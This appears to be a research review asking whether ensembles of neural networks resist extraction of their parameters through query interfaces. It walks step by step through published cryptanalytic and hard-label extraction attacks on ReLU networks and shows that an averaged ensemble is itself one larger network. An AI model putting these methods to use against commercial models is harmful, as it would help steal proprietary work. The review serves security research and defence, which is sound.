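# Do ensembles of models resist extraction of their parameters?

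## What extraction means and what an ensemble is supposed to change

Model extraction is the use of a machine-learning model's answers to recover its parameters, or to build a second model that behaves like it. The target is usually a commercial model that a company keeps on its own servers. Customers can't see inside the model, but they can send inputs and read outputs through a programming interface (an API), often for a fee per query. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes how this interface also lets an attacker probe the model systematically. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) divides attackers by motive into those engaged in theft and those engaged in reconnaissance. Thieves want the model without paying for its data, design and training. Attackers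 doing reconnaissance want a private copy on which to prepare a different attack, such as a search for inputs that the original will misclassify.

An ensemble is a set of *k* models, called members, served behind one interface. Engineers have long used ensembles because several models together tend to predict more accurately than one. The separate argument for their security is that an attacker should have more to recover from *k* networks than from one. How far this holds depends on what the attacker wants and how the service combines its members' answers.

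### Parameters, queries and answers

A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers in it, its parameters, whose values come from training. Most work on exact extraction concerns ReLU networks. With one hidden layer, such a network computes

$$f(x) = A_2 \max(0,\; A_1 x + b_1) + b_2 .$$

The matrices $A_1$ and $A_2$ hold the weights, and the vectors $b_1$ and $b_2$ hold the biases. Each row of $A_1$ and its entry in $b_1$ define one neuron, which computes a weighted sum of the inputs plus a bias. The function max(0, ·), called ReLU for "rectified linear unit", keeps this sum if it is positive and replaces it with zero if it is negative. A neuron is active when its sum is positive and inactive when it is negative. An input at which the sum is zero is a critical point of that neuron. Deeper networks feed the output of one such layer into the next.

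Even small networks have many parameters. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov, 2020) attacks, among others, a network with 784 inputs, 32 neurons and one output, for a total of 25,120 weights. The paper also notes that training involves chance, so two training runs of the same design end with different parameters. An ensemble of *k* members with the same design therefore still contains *k* different sets of parameters.

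The attacker can only send inputs and read what comes back. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, list five kinds of answer, here in rising order of detail:

- the hard label, meaning only the name of the most likely class
- the label and its probability
- the few most likely classes with their probabilities
- the probabilities of all classes
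- the raw output, meaning the numbers (logits) that the network computes before any conversion to probabilities

The outputs at the two ends of this list differ greatly in size. A label from *K* classes carries at most log₂ *K* bits, as Biswas, Ojha and colleagues (2026) point out in *Extraction meets Distillation*. For a ten-class classifier that is 3.3 bits per answer, while ten raw outputs in 64-bit arithmetic take up 640. The bound applies to a single answer, and Biswas and colleagues stress that it sets no minimum on the work needed to recover the parameters. Full probabilities reveal almost as much as raw outputs, since their logarithms give the logits up to one shared constant. Public services usually don't return logits, according to Ito, Miura and Todo (2026) in *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*.

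Researchers measure an attack by how many queries and how much computation it needs. For the exact attacks, they typically assume that the attacker knows the architecture (the number of layers and their sizes) and may submit any input, including meaningless ones, and that the network runs in high-precision arithmetic.

### Three aims

**Parameter recovery** means finding the weights and biases themselves. The most precise methods are called cryptanalytic extraction because they treat the network as a cipher and its parameters as the secret key. Chen and colleagues calculate that a network with *m* parameters, each a 64-bit number, has a key of 64 × *m* bits. That is far too long to guess, so attackers instead choose queries that exploit the network's geometry. Carlini and colleagues observe that cryptographers needed decades to build ciphers that withstand chosen queries, whereas neural networks,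 which are designed for accuracy, are not built to withstand them.

**Functional equivalence** means that two models give the same output on every input. Computers have finite precision, so practical definitions allow some deviation. Carlini and colleagues call two models (ε, δ)-functionally equivalent on a set of inputs if their outputs differ by at most ε on at least a fraction 1 − δ of the set. For hard labels, Ito and colleagues require only that the labels agree on a stated fraction of inputs drawn from a stated distribution. The distribution matters because it can be unlike the data the model was trained on. Their attack reached over 98% agreement with networks trained on small images of digits and clothing, but they measured this on 100,000 inputs of random noise.

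An attacker is not guaranteed to be able to achieve equivalence. Jagielski and colleagues construct networks that output zero everywhere except in a tiny region of the input space, which an attacker may need exponentially many queries to find. They also prove that deciding whether two networks are equivalent is NP-hard even when both sets of weights are known, which means that no efficient method is believed to exist for all cases. Successful attacks work because trained networks are rarely as difficult as these worst cases.

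A **clone** (many papers say "substitute" or "surrogate") is a model that the attacker trains on the target's answers. It imitates the target's behaviour but need not share any of its weights, or even its architecture. Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues (2025), in *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good*, counted 97 papers with methods for stealing behaviour, nearly half of them aimed at image classifiers. A clone's success can be measured by accuracy, the share of inputs on which it is right, or by fidelity, the share on which it agrees with the target. If the target gets 90 test images out of 100 right, a clone with perfect fidelity repeats all ten mistakes. A clone that gets 95 right must disagree with the target on at least five images, so it has higher accuracy but lower fidelity.

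The same split appears in language models. The 2026 benchmark *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* compared six attacks with equal query budgets and found that the attack whose text most resembled the target's did not solve the most tasks. Even clones with about equal fidelity to their target can differ considerably on other measures, including fairness between groups, as Baltz, Hara and Aïvodji (2026) found in *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity*.

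A model with exactly recovered parameters is functionally equivalent to the target and so has perfect fidelity. But high fidelity is weak evidence that anyone has found the parameters. When Biswas and colleagues withheld the true weights from one step of their reconstruction, that step got more of the neurons' signs wrong, yet the finished model still agreed with the target on most inputs.

### Why "the" parameters are never fully recoverable

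Some differences between parameter sets leave no trace in the outputs. Take a network with one input and two neurons:

$$f(x) = 3\max(0,\, 2x - 2) + 5\max(0,\, -x + 3).$$

At *x* = 2 the first neuron outputs 2 and the second outputs 1, so *f*(2) = 6 + 5 = 11. Writing the two terms in the opposite order renumbers the neurons but doesn't change *f*. We can also double the first neuron's weight and bias, which gives max(0, 4*x* − 4), and halve its outgoing weight from 3 to 1.5. At *x* = 2 the neuron then outputs 4 instead of 2, but it still contributes 6 to the sum. Its contribution stays the same at every *x*, and for any positive factor in place of 2, because multiplying a ReLU's input by a positive factor multiplies its output by the same factor.

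A negative factor does not work, because the neuron max(0, −2*x* + 2) outputs 0 at *x* = 2, where the original outputs 2, and no outgoing weight can turn that 0 into a 2. So the attacker does have to determine the sign.

Rescaling by a positive factor also does not move the bends in the graph of *f*, which are at *x* = 1 and *x* = 3, the critical points of its two neurons. An attacker who finds the bend at *x* = 1 learns that the ratio of the first neuron's weight to its bias is 2 to −2, but does not learn their size. A neuron's signature is its weights and bias, known up to one common factor.

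This freedom gives the defender very little protection. By Chen and colleagues' count, rescaling removes one unknown per neuron, so the network with 25,120 weights and 32 neurons still has 25,088 unknowns. An attacker who sees only hard labels can determine slightly less, because multiplying every class score by the same positive number, or adding the same amount to each, never changes which class scores highest. Parameter recovery always means recovery up to changes of this kind.

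### Three ways to combine the members

Let an ensemble have three members, each of which classifies a picture as a cat, a dog or a fox. On one particular picture their probabilities are:

| | Cat | Dog | Fox | Member's own label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 | cat |
| Member 2 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.15 | cat |
| Member 3 | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.10 | dog |

An **averaged ensemble** returns the mean of its members' outputs, here 0.33 for cat, 0.55 for dog and 0.12 for fox. If the service returns only a label, it returns "dog". The answer depends on all three members, but a single answer does not reveal any one member's output. If member 1's figure for "cat" rose by 0.05 and member 2's fell by the same amount, the mean would not change. *MISLEADER* (2025), a defence against cloning, averages class probabilities this way. A service could instead average the logits, which can give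 a different result.

A **voting ensemble** returns the class that most members choose. Here "cat" wins by two votes to one, although the average favoured "dog", because voting discards each member's confidence. Random forests, which combine many decision trees (chains of yes-or-no threshold tests), often classify by vote.

In a **selecting ensemble**, one member answers each query, chosen at random or by a secret rule. The best-known design is the Ensemble of Diverse Models (EDM), which Kariyappa, Prakash and Qureshi (2021) proposed in *Protecting DNNs from Theft Using an Ensemble of Diverse Models*. EDM applies a secret hash function *H* to the input *x* and sends the query to member 1 + (*H*(*x*) mod *k*). If our picture hashes to 8, the remainder after dividing by 3 is 2, so member 3 answers and the user sees 0.05, 0.85 and 0.10. A picture that hashes to 9 would go to member 1. Each answer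 is one member's unmixed output, but the attacker doesn't know which member produced it.

EDM also trains its members to be accurate on ordinary inputs and to disagree on out-of-distribution inputs, which are unlike the training data. An attacker without the training data has to query with such inputs, so the answers are inconsistent from one query to the next. The hash has to ignore small rotations or changes of contrast. Otherwise the attacker could alter one picture slightly until every member had answered it, then average the answers. Kariyappa and colleagues say they built EDM to make clones less accurate, and they did not set out to prevent parameter recovery.

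### The claim

The idea that combining models might hinder extraction is about as old as the modern literature on extraction. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016) suggested, without reporting an experiment, that attackers might get only "relatively coarse approximations" of a random forest. In *TrEEStealer*, an attack on decision trees, Sander, Rabich and colleagues (2026) wrote that ensembles are "commonly viewed as a practical mitigation", because a vote or a mean hides the individual trees from anyone who sees only the final prediction.

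Neither work quantifies the benefit. The strongest version of the claim would be that an attacker extracting an ensemble of *k* members must recover *k* complete sets of parameters from answers that do not show what each member contributed. For five separately trained copies of the network above, the attacker would have to recover 125,600 weights instead of 25,120.

An attacker may not need all *k* sets of parameters. One who wants a working classifier might be content with a clone of the ensemble's combined behaviour, or with one good member. A single member of EDM would be valuable. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, EDM was right 94.35% of the time with one member answering each query, compared with 94.83% for an ordinary single network.

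The other is how the attack's queries and running time grow with *k*. A longer key makes guessing exponentially harder, but an attack that finds neurons one at a time may simply take longer. Carlini and colleagues recovered a network with 100,480 parameters in about 3 million queries and under an hour. If both grew in proportion to *k*, extracting ten such members would take 30 million queries and less than ten hours, which would only inconvenience an attacker. If each added member doubled them, ten would take about 1.5 billion queries and up to three weeks. The ensemble would protect its parameters the way a cipher protects its key only if the members' query counts multiplied, giving 3 million to the tenth power.

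### What the attacker may know

Any estimate of what extraction requires depends on how much the attacker knows about the defence. An adaptive attacker knows how the defence works, though not its secrets, and tailors the attack to it. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), a study of defences against deliberately misleading inputs, defines an adaptive attack as one designed after the defender has completely specified the defence, and limited only by the agreed threat model. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) goes further and states that there is no justification for studying an attacker who is unaware of the defence. When an existing attack fails against a new defence, the reason may be only that the attack was tuned for a different target.

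The principle behind this comes from nineteenth-century military cryptography. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025) traces it to Auguste Kerckhoffs, who held that a system should stay secure even when the enemy knows its design. A defence may still keep a key secret, because a key, unlike a design, can be replaced quickly if it leaks.

Extraction research now tests defences on these terms. *Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) assumes an attacker who knows the architecture and the defence mechanism and has unlimited choice of inputs, but doesn't know the parameters, the training data or the network's internal values. For an ensemble, the equivalent attacker knows *k*, the combination rule and how the members were trained to differ, but not the members' weights or any key that decides which member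 answers. EDM relies on somewhat more secrecy, since Kariyappa and colleagues also count on the attacker not knowing the architecture of the small network that computes the hash. By Kerckhoffs's standard, that architecture is part of the design, and only the hash network's trained weights qualify as a key.

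## How the parameters of a single network are recovered

Researchers developed cryptanalytic extraction against single networks, so any estimate of the work needed to extract an ensemble has to start from the work needed to extract one network. A ReLU network divides its input space into regions, and inside each region the output is a linear function of the input. The slopes of that function change only at critical points, where a neuron switches on or off. An attacker who finds a critical point and measures the slopes on both sides learns the weights of the neuron that switched, up to a common factor.

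Earlier attacks used this fact on networks with one or two hidden layers. In 2020, Carlini and colleagues used it in a procedure that works layer by layer and, in principle, at any depth. Most later attacks follow the same steps: find critical points, compute signatures, group them by neuron, determine the signs, remove the layer and start again.

### The steps on a network with two hidden neurons

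Let the target have two inputs and two hidden neurons, P and Q:

$$f(x_1, x_2) = 3\underbrace{\max(0,\; 2x_1 + x_2 - 4)}_{P} + 2\underbrace{\max(0,\; -x_1 + 3x_2 + 5)}_{Q} + 1 .$$

The attacker knows this layout and can query *f* anywhere, but doesn't know the nine numbers in it.

The search for critical points runs along a line through the input space, here the points (*t*, 0). Two nearby queries give the local slope. Near *t* = 0 the outputs are *f*(0, 0) = 11 and *f*(0.1, 0) = 10.8, so the slope is −2. Near *t* = 4 they are *f*(3.9, 0) = 14.6 and *f*(4, 0) = 15, so the slope is 4. Some neuron must have switched in between. If only one did, the output follows 11 − 2*t* and then 4*t* − 1, which meet at *t* = 2, where both equal 7. Querying that point gives *f*(2, 0) = 7, which confirms the prediction.

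Suppose the attacker had instead compared *t* = 0 with *t* = 10, where the slope is 6 and the output follows 6*t* − 11. Those two lines meet at *t* = 2.75 at a height of 5.5, but the network's output there is 10. The mismatch means the interval contains more than one bend, so the attacker halves it, tries again, and finds another bend at *t* = 5.

At each bend the attacker now measures the slopes in both input directions, a little to either side. The table adds a critical point from a different line, (*t*, 2):

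| Critical point | Slopes before it | Slopes after it | Change | Signature (weights; bias) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | (−2, 6) | (4, 9) | (6, 3) | (1, 0.5; −2) |
| (5, 0) | (4, 9) | (6, 3) | (2, −6) | (1, −3; −5) |
| (1, 2) | (−2, 6) | (4, 9) | (6, 3) | (1, 0.5; −2) |

Only P switches at (2, 0). Q contributes the same slopes on both sides, so subtracting one side's slopes from the other's removes Q and leaves P's incoming weights multiplied by its outgoing weight, 3 × (2, 1) = (6, 3). The attacker can't separate the 3 from the (2, 1), but the ratio is enough for a signature, and dividing by the first entry gives (1, 0.5). A neuron's sum is zero at its critical point, so 1 × 2 + 0.5 × 0 + *b* = 0 and the bias *b* is −2. The point (1, 2) gives the same signature, so the attacker infers that both points belong to one neuron.

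Q's true weights and bias are (−1, 3; 5), so its recovered signature has the wrong sign. The attacker detects this by moving away from Q's critical point in a direction that leaves P's sum unchanged. Moving from (5, 0) to (5.1, −0.2) raises the candidate sum *x*₁ − 3*x*₂ − 5 from 0 to 0.7, which would switch Q on and change the output *f* if the sign were right. Instead, *f* stays at 19, while the opposite move, to (4.9, 0.2), raises it to 20.4. Q is therefore active where the candidate sum is negative, and the attacker multiplies its signature by −1. The same test at (2, 0) confirms that P's signature has the right sign.

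The attacker can now compute what both hidden neurons output for any input, and only a linear function of those two outputs remains unknown. Calling the outputs *p* and *q*, that function is *up* + *vq* + *c*. Earlier queries already determine it. At (0, 0), *p* = 0, *q* = 5 and *f* = 11. At (2, 0), *p* = 0, *q* = 3 and *f* = 7. So *v* = 2 and *c* = 1. At (5, 0), *p* = 3, *q* = 0 and *f* = 19, so *u* = 6. The recovered network is

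$$\hat f(x_1, x_2) = 6\max(0,\; x_1 + 0.5x_2 - 2) + 2\max(0,\; -x_1 + 3x_2 + 5) + 1 ,$$

which equals the target at every input, though with P's weights on a different scale.

### Peeling off layers

When a network has several hidden layers, the attacker first recovers the layer nearest the input, then computes that layer's outputs and treats the remaining layers as a smaller network. This is called "peeling off" a layer, and it causes problems that don't arise in the small example.

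A search along a line finds critical points of neurons in every layer but doesn't show which layer each point belongs to. Carlini and colleagues sort the points by whether their signatures are consistent. The critical points of a first-layer neuron lie on a flat surface, so they all yield the same signature. The surface of a deeper neuron bends wherever it crosses that of an earlier neuron, so the first-layer calculation yields a different signature at almost every point. Signatures that recur therefore belong to the first layer. If the search is equally likely to hit each of a network's *N* neurons, the attacker needs well over *N* log *N* critical points to see every neuron at least twice.

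The attacker also can't set the inputs of a deeper layer one at a time, so they nudge the network's own input in random directions, compute how the recovered layers respond, and solve a system of linear equations for the weights. At any input, about half of the preceding neurons are inactive and pass on zero, which hides the weights attached to them. Each critical point therefore gives only part of a signature, and the parts have to be merged. Suppose one point gives (2, 4, ?, 6) and another gives (1, ?, 5, 3). The first and last entries are known in both, and those of the first point are exactly twice those of the second. This suggests that both points belong to the same neuron, with the signature (2, 4, 10, 6). Real signatures have many more entries, which makes a chance match unlikely.

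Small errors grow from layer to layer. Carlini and colleagues measured slopes from tiny differences in input, which gave them about 20 bits of precision in the first layer, an error of roughly 10⁻⁶. The error grew to 10⁻⁴ in the second layer, which could be enough to prevent them from reconstructing the third. To reduce it, they used the rough weights to predict a neuron's critical points, searched nearby in the real network for the actual points, and solved for the weights again. This cut the relative error from about 2⁻¹⁵ to 2⁻³⁵ or better.

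Their costs for four networks, with the numbers of neurons in order from input to output, were:

| Network | Weights | Queries | Largest error in a recovered parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 784–32–1 | 25,120 | about 600,000 | 2⁻³⁰·² |
| 784–128–1 | 100,480 | about 3 million | 2⁻²⁹·⁴ |
| 40–20–10–10–1 | 1,110 | about 230,000 | 2⁻²⁷·¹ |
| 80–40–20–1 | 4,020 | about 370,000 | 2⁻³⁹·⁷ |

From the first row to the second, the number of hidden neurons increases 4 times and the number of queries 4.9 times, so an attacker needs only somewhat more queries per neuron when a single layer is wider. The deeper networks are much smaller but needed far more queries per weight.

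### Signs, and the step from exponential to polynomial time

All four of those networks are contracting, meaning that each layer is no wider than the one before it. The sign test on P and Q depended on this. If the example had a third hidden neuron, the attacker would have needed a direction in the two-dimensional input space that changes the third sum but not the other two, and in general there isn't one. A layer with more neurons than inputs is called expanding, and Carlini and colleagues note that almost all interesting networks expand somewhere. The sign test can also fail on a deeper layer that contracts, because the ReLUs before it never output negative values.

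For expanding networks, the 2020 attack tries every combination of signs in a layer. It checks each combination against critical points of the next layer, which fit a single linear equation only if the signs are right. The attacker runs these checks on their own computer, so the number of queries stays polynomial, meaning that it grows no faster than some fixed power of the network's size. But the computing time is exponential, because each extra neuron in the layer doubles it. A layer of 10 neurons has 1,024 combinations, while a layer of 256 has 2²⁵⁶, which is far too many to try.

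In *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, Canales-Martínez, Chavez-Saab and colleagues (2023) replaced the guessing with a statistical test called the neuron wiggle. Starting at a critical point, the attacker changes the input slightly in the direction that moves the target neuron most and the other neurons much less. The change passes through the neuron's ReLU to the output only on the side where the neuron is active, so comparing the two sides indicates the neuron's sign. The other neurons add noise, so a single comparison can give the wrong sign, but in the experiments 200 critical points per neuron gave the right one in nearly every layer. The last hidden layer needed a separate method, because a neuron with a very small outgoing weight barely affects the output.

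They tested this on a network for CIFAR-10 with eight hidden layers of 256 neurons and about 1.2 million parameters. Finding all 2,048 signs took 32 minutes on a 256-core computer. The experiment assumed the signatures were already known, so this time covers only the signs.

That assumption mattered when Foerster and colleagues combined the 2020 signature method with the newer sign tests and measured both in *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* (2024). Recovering the signatures took most of the time, and recovery failed beyond the third layer. The signs of some neurons also stayed ambiguous no matter how many critical points the attack tested, so for these neurons they went back to trying both signs.

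In *Navigating the Deep* (2025, published at EUROCRYPT 2026), Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues traced the failure to two faults in the signature step. In deep layers, the attacker's equations often contain fewer independent conditions than there are unknown weights, and the old method then returned a wrong signature. Critical points from later layers can also produce signatures that agree with one another, so the attacker mistakes them for neurons of the layer under attack. Liu and colleagues collected more equations to supply the missing conditions and filtered out the critical points from later layers. They also combined two of the polynomial sign methods, which removed the need for guessing. This produced the first complete attack, from queries to finished model, that runs in polynomial time.

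They demonstrated it on networks with eight hidden layers of eight neurons, trained on handwritten digits (MNIST) or CIFAR-10. The recovered model's relative error was at most 3.6 × 10⁻⁴ on 73% of the input space. This is a large gain in depth, but the layers are very narrow. Guessing the signs of eight neurons takes only 256 attempts, so these experiments barely test the sign step. In the CIFAR-10 network, 24,576 of the 25,032 weights belong to the first layer, which is the easiest to recover.

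### Extraction from labels alone

The attacks described so far need numerical outputs. If the service returns only a class name, the attacker can't measure a slope, and crossing a critical point usually changes nothing visible. The attacker can still observe the decision boundary, the set of inputs at which the label changes. The first attack to use it, by Chen, Dong and colleagues, took exponential time and recovered the parameters of networks with at most four hidden neurons.

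*Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack based on the fact that the decision boundary bends wherever it crosses a neuron's critical surface. Suppose the service in the worked example reports only whether *f* exceeds 7. The boundary rises with a slope of 1/3 up to the point (2, 0), then falls with a slope of −4/9, because P switches on there. An attacker can find this critical point of P by following the boundary to the bend, without seeing the value of *f*.

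The attack does this in many dimensions. It takes two inputs with different labels and halves the distance between them until it locates the boundary. It then walks along the boundary until the labels show that the boundary has changed direction. The paper calls this place a dual point. There, the attack works out the boundary's orientation on both sides. The two flat pieces of the boundary meet in an edge that lies within the neuron's critical surface.

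With three inputs, the critical surface is a plane and the edge is a line in it. The plane could still rotate about that line, so fixing it takes a second line, from another dual point of the same neuron. Two lines from different neurons almost never lie in a common plane, so the attacker can use the same calculation to group dual points by neuron.

The attack finds the signs by measuring how far the boundary continues before it bends again. In a layer of *d* neurons, a suitable step moves the target neuron's sum by some amount ε and each of the others by about ε/√*d*. Together, the others contribute a change of about ε. The target adds nothing to this if it is inactive, but if it is active it adds another ε at a right angle, for a total of about √2 ε. Neurons in later layers therefore change faster on the active side and tend to reach their critical points sooner. In practice the speeds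 differed by a factor of about 1.2 rather than the predicted 1.4, so the attacker takes a majority vote over many dual points. If 55% of comparisons identify the correct side, about 1,000 comparisons give 99% confidence.

Carlini and colleagues applied these steps to a CIFAR-10 classifier with 832 hidden neurons in four layers and 935,370 parameters. Recovering the signatures took about 16 hours on a 256-core machine with graphics processors, and recovering the signs took about 8.5 hours. All the signs were correct, and the weights were usually correct to 18 bits or more.

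This was a test of the components, not a complete attack through the interface. For each layer, the researchers assumed that the preceding layers were known perfectly. They calculated the boundary's orientation from the model's formula, which a real attacker doesn't have. They also left out the time for grouping dual points by neuron, which they estimated would take weeks of computation for a million points compared pair by pair.

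### Is it really polynomial?

The claim of polynomial time also depends on finding dual points for every neuron. Ito, Miura and Todo (2025) showed in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* that this fails in deep networks. They trained networks with 20 layers of 256 neurons on images of digits and clothing, then fed them random inputs. In each layer, they measured how often the least frequently active neuron was active and how often the least frequently inactive neuron was inactive. Both frequencies fell exponentially with depth.

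A neuron that rarely switches between active and inactive seldom bends the decision boundary, so its dual points are harder to find. Ito and colleagues found that the rate at which an attacker discovers them is proportional to 2*p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability that the neuron is active. This is 0.5 for a neuron active half the time and 0.000002 for one that is inactive on one input in a million, so the attacker has to search 250,000 times as long for the second neuron's dual points.

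Neurons that are almost always inactive hardly hinder the attack, because the attacker can leave them out. But a neuron that is almost always active influences every later layer. When Ito and colleagues left one such neuron out of the ninth layer, the signatures recovered for the tenth were wrong. Collecting more dual points reduced the error at first and then stopped helping.

Canales-Martínez and colleagues had anticipated such neurons but found no always-active ones in their trained network, which had eight hidden layers. The 2024 hard-label experiment used four. The two sets of results are therefore compatible, since the method may be polynomial in practice for shallow networks but become exponential as depth increases.

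Ito and colleagues get around this problem in the same paper with a method called cross-layer extraction. It uses dual points of the next layer, which are easier to find, to recover the always-active neuron's influence without observing it switch. The method does not strictly recover the parameters, but the copy matches the target as long as that neuron stays active. This makes the two equivalent on nearly all inputs, which is all most attackers would want.

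*End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*, one of two further replies from 2026, presents a complete attack that uses only the network's output labels and recovers the signs efficiently.

The other reply, *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* by Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026), speeds up the grouping of dual points. They compute a vector from each dual point that is nearly parallel to the weights of the neuron responsible. Checking whether two points match then takes one vector multiplication, whereas the older method had to analyse a large matrix. Grouping 2,000 points took about one minute instead of 847 hours. For 100,000 points from the first layer of the 832-neuron architecture, they estimated that the older method would need over 825,000 hours, or 94 years. Their method recovered the layer in 6.4 hours, though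 the search for the dual points still made some use of the model's internal gradients.

They also ran a test without any such help, on a network with 64 inputs and four hidden layers of 64 neurons:

| Layer | Signatures recovered | Queries | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | all 64 | about 21 million | 0.05 |
| 2 | all 64 | about 1.8 billion | 4.2 |
| 3 | 26 of 64 | about 4.9 billion | 6.6 |

They stopped at that point. The computing time is modest, but a commercial service would probably notice billions of queries from one customer, and would charge for them.

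### Where the method stands in late 2026

The attack only partly carries over to convolutional networks, the standard design for images, which slide a small grid of weights called a kernel across the picture. Canales-Martínez and colleagues pointed out that such a layer is equivalent to an ordinary layer with mostly zero weights, so the attack should work on it. But many of these networks also use max pooling, which keeps the largest value in each small patch. The output then bends where two values in a patch tie for largest, as well as where a neuron switches, and the attacker has to treat the ties separately.

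Once the attacker does, the design becomes a weakness. Every position in the picture shares the same kernel, so every critical point in a layer carries information about the same few weights. Chen and colleagues recovered both convolutional layers of LeNet-5, a small classic network for reading digits, using only the labels it returned. The kernels of those layers contain 2,550 weights, and the attack took 12.65 hours and about 2.1 billion queries.

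Attackers of convolutional networks no longer need to know the architecture either. In *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting*, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026) infer it from vectors the attack already produces. For example, the positions of the nonzero entries show the kernel's size and how far it moves at each step. The researchers identified the architecture of every network they tested, with few additional queries.

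Extraction is less settled for activation functions other than ReLU. The original method needs sharp bends, so it fails on smooth functions such as the sigmoid. It can work on functions made of straight pieces, some of which are easier targets than ReLU. Leaky ReLU shrinks negative sums instead of replacing them with zero, so a neuron does not hide the weights behind it by outputting zero for every negative sum. In the largest network they tested, Biswas and colleagues recovered 51 to 57 neurons of the deepest hidden layer with leaky ReLU and none with ReLU, although they had access to the target's internal values in both cases. *Delving into Cryptanalytic Extraction of PReLU Neural Networks* (2025) adapts the approach to PReLU, a variant that learns how much to shrink negative sums. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation* (2026) begins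 to address the gated units common in language models, but it attacks one block on its own, which is still far from attacking a block inside a model.

Numerical precision may be the most practical barrier. The attacks generally assume that the target computes with 64-bit numbers, but large models commonly use 16 bits or fewer. In the worked example, the attacker measured a slope of 6 near (1.9, 0), where the output is about 7.2. In the usual 16-bit format, neighbouring numbers near 7.2 are 1/256 apart. If the service rounds its outputs to that format, the attacker would measure a slope of 6.25 from two queries 0.01 apart, and 7.8 from two queries 0.001 apart. A wider step would reduce the rounding error, but in a network with thousands of neurons it is likely to cross another neuron's critical surface and spoil the measurement.

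*ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026) studies how to extract weights by measuring a chip's power consumption. It rules out query-based attacks for its own targets because those attacks have succeeded on relatively small or simple networks running at high precision, whereas its targets are convolutional networks that expand and compute in 16 bits.

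## Averaging the members: how many parameters the attacker faces and what they cost

Attacks on single networks also apply to an ensemble that averages its members' raw outputs, because the average of several ReLU networks is itself a ReLU network. An attacker can treat the *k* models as one larger network and extract that. This network has *k* times as many neurons as a single member, so the ensemble's protection depends on how much harder the attack becomes as the number of neurons grows.

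No known published experiment runs cryptanalytic extraction on an ensemble. Researchers have extended the method to other kinds of network, and *Breaking TraintoDefend*, from November 2026, cites attacks on convolutional networks, graph networks and networks with various activation functions. For now, any estimate of the work needed to extract an ensemble's parameters has to be derived from the algebra of averaging and from measurements on single networks.

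### The average as a single network

Take two small members with one input each. Member 1 computes 4 max(0, *x* − 1) + 1, and member 2 computes 2 max(0, −*x* + 3) + 5. Their average is

$$2\max(0,\; x-1) + \max(0,\; -x+3) + 3 ,$$

which is a network with two hidden neurons. At *x* = 2 the members output 5 and 7, and the formula gives 2 + 1 + 3 = 6.

The same works for any *k* members with one hidden layer. Write $A_1^{(j)}$, $b_1^{(j)}$, $A_2^{(j)}$ and $b_2^{(j)}$ for the weights and biases of member *j*. Then

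$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} f_j(x) = \frac{1}{k}\begin{pmatrix} A_2^{(1)} & \cdots & A_2^{(k)} \end{pmatrix} \max\left(0,\; \begin{pmatrix} A_1^{(1)} \\ \vdots \\ A_1^{(k)} \end{pmatrix} x + \begin{pmatrix} b_1^{(1)} \\ \vdots \\ b_1^{(k)} \end{pmatrix}\right) + \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} b_2^{(j)} .$$

All members read the same input, so their first-layer weights can stack into one tall matrix. ReLU acts on each entry separately, so it doesn't mix the members. The output weights, placed side by side, multiply each member's hidden values by that member's own weights and add the results.

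In deeper members, every hidden layer after the first becomes a block-diagonal matrix, with the members' own matrices along the diagonal and zeros everywhere else:

$$A_i = \begin{pmatrix} A_i^{(1)} & 0 & \cdots & 0 \\ 0 & A_i^{(2)} & \cdots & 0 \\ \vdots & & \ddots & \vdots \\ 0 & 0 & \cdots & A_i^{(k)} \end{pmatrix} .$$

The proof goes layer by layer. If the joined network holds every member's hidden values after layer *i* − 1, stacked one member above the next, this matrix multiplies each member's values by that member's weights alone. Adding the stacked biases and applying ReLU gives every member's values after layer *i*. The stacked first layer gives the values after layer 1, and the output layer averages the *k* members' outputs.

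The members don't need equal depth. A hidden layer's outputs are never negative, so ReLU leaves them unchanged when an extra layer copies them. Adding such layers to a shallower member can make it as deep as the deepest one. The mean can also be weighted, since each member's weight multiplies its output layer.

### What the attacker cannot learn and does not need

In the small example, the average shows bends at *x* = 1 and *x* = 3 but not which member produced which. One member could hold both neurons while the other outputs zero everywhere:

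$$4\max(0,\; x-1) + 2\max(0,\; -x+3) + 6 \quad\text{and}\quad 0 .$$

These two have the same average as the original pair. The attacker also can't recover the output biases 1 and 5, because only their mean, 3, affects the answers.

For five members with 128 hidden neurons each, there are more than 10⁴³⁹ ways to divide the 640 neurons into five equal groups. Every division gives the same function, so no query can distinguish between them. An attacker who wants to copy the service can put all 640 neurons in one network, so not knowing the division gives the defender almost no protection. But the answers don't determine what any one member computes, which matters to an attacker who wants a single member, perhaps because it takes less compute to run.

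In deeper members, a second-layer neuron has nonzero weights only from its own member's first-layer neurons, so the attacker can tell from the recovered weights which neurons belong together. The attacker still recovers only the mean of the members' output biases, which leaves one unknown number per class for each member. An attacker with some labelled examples could estimate those numbers by adjusting them until the separated member classifies well.

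### How queries and precision scale

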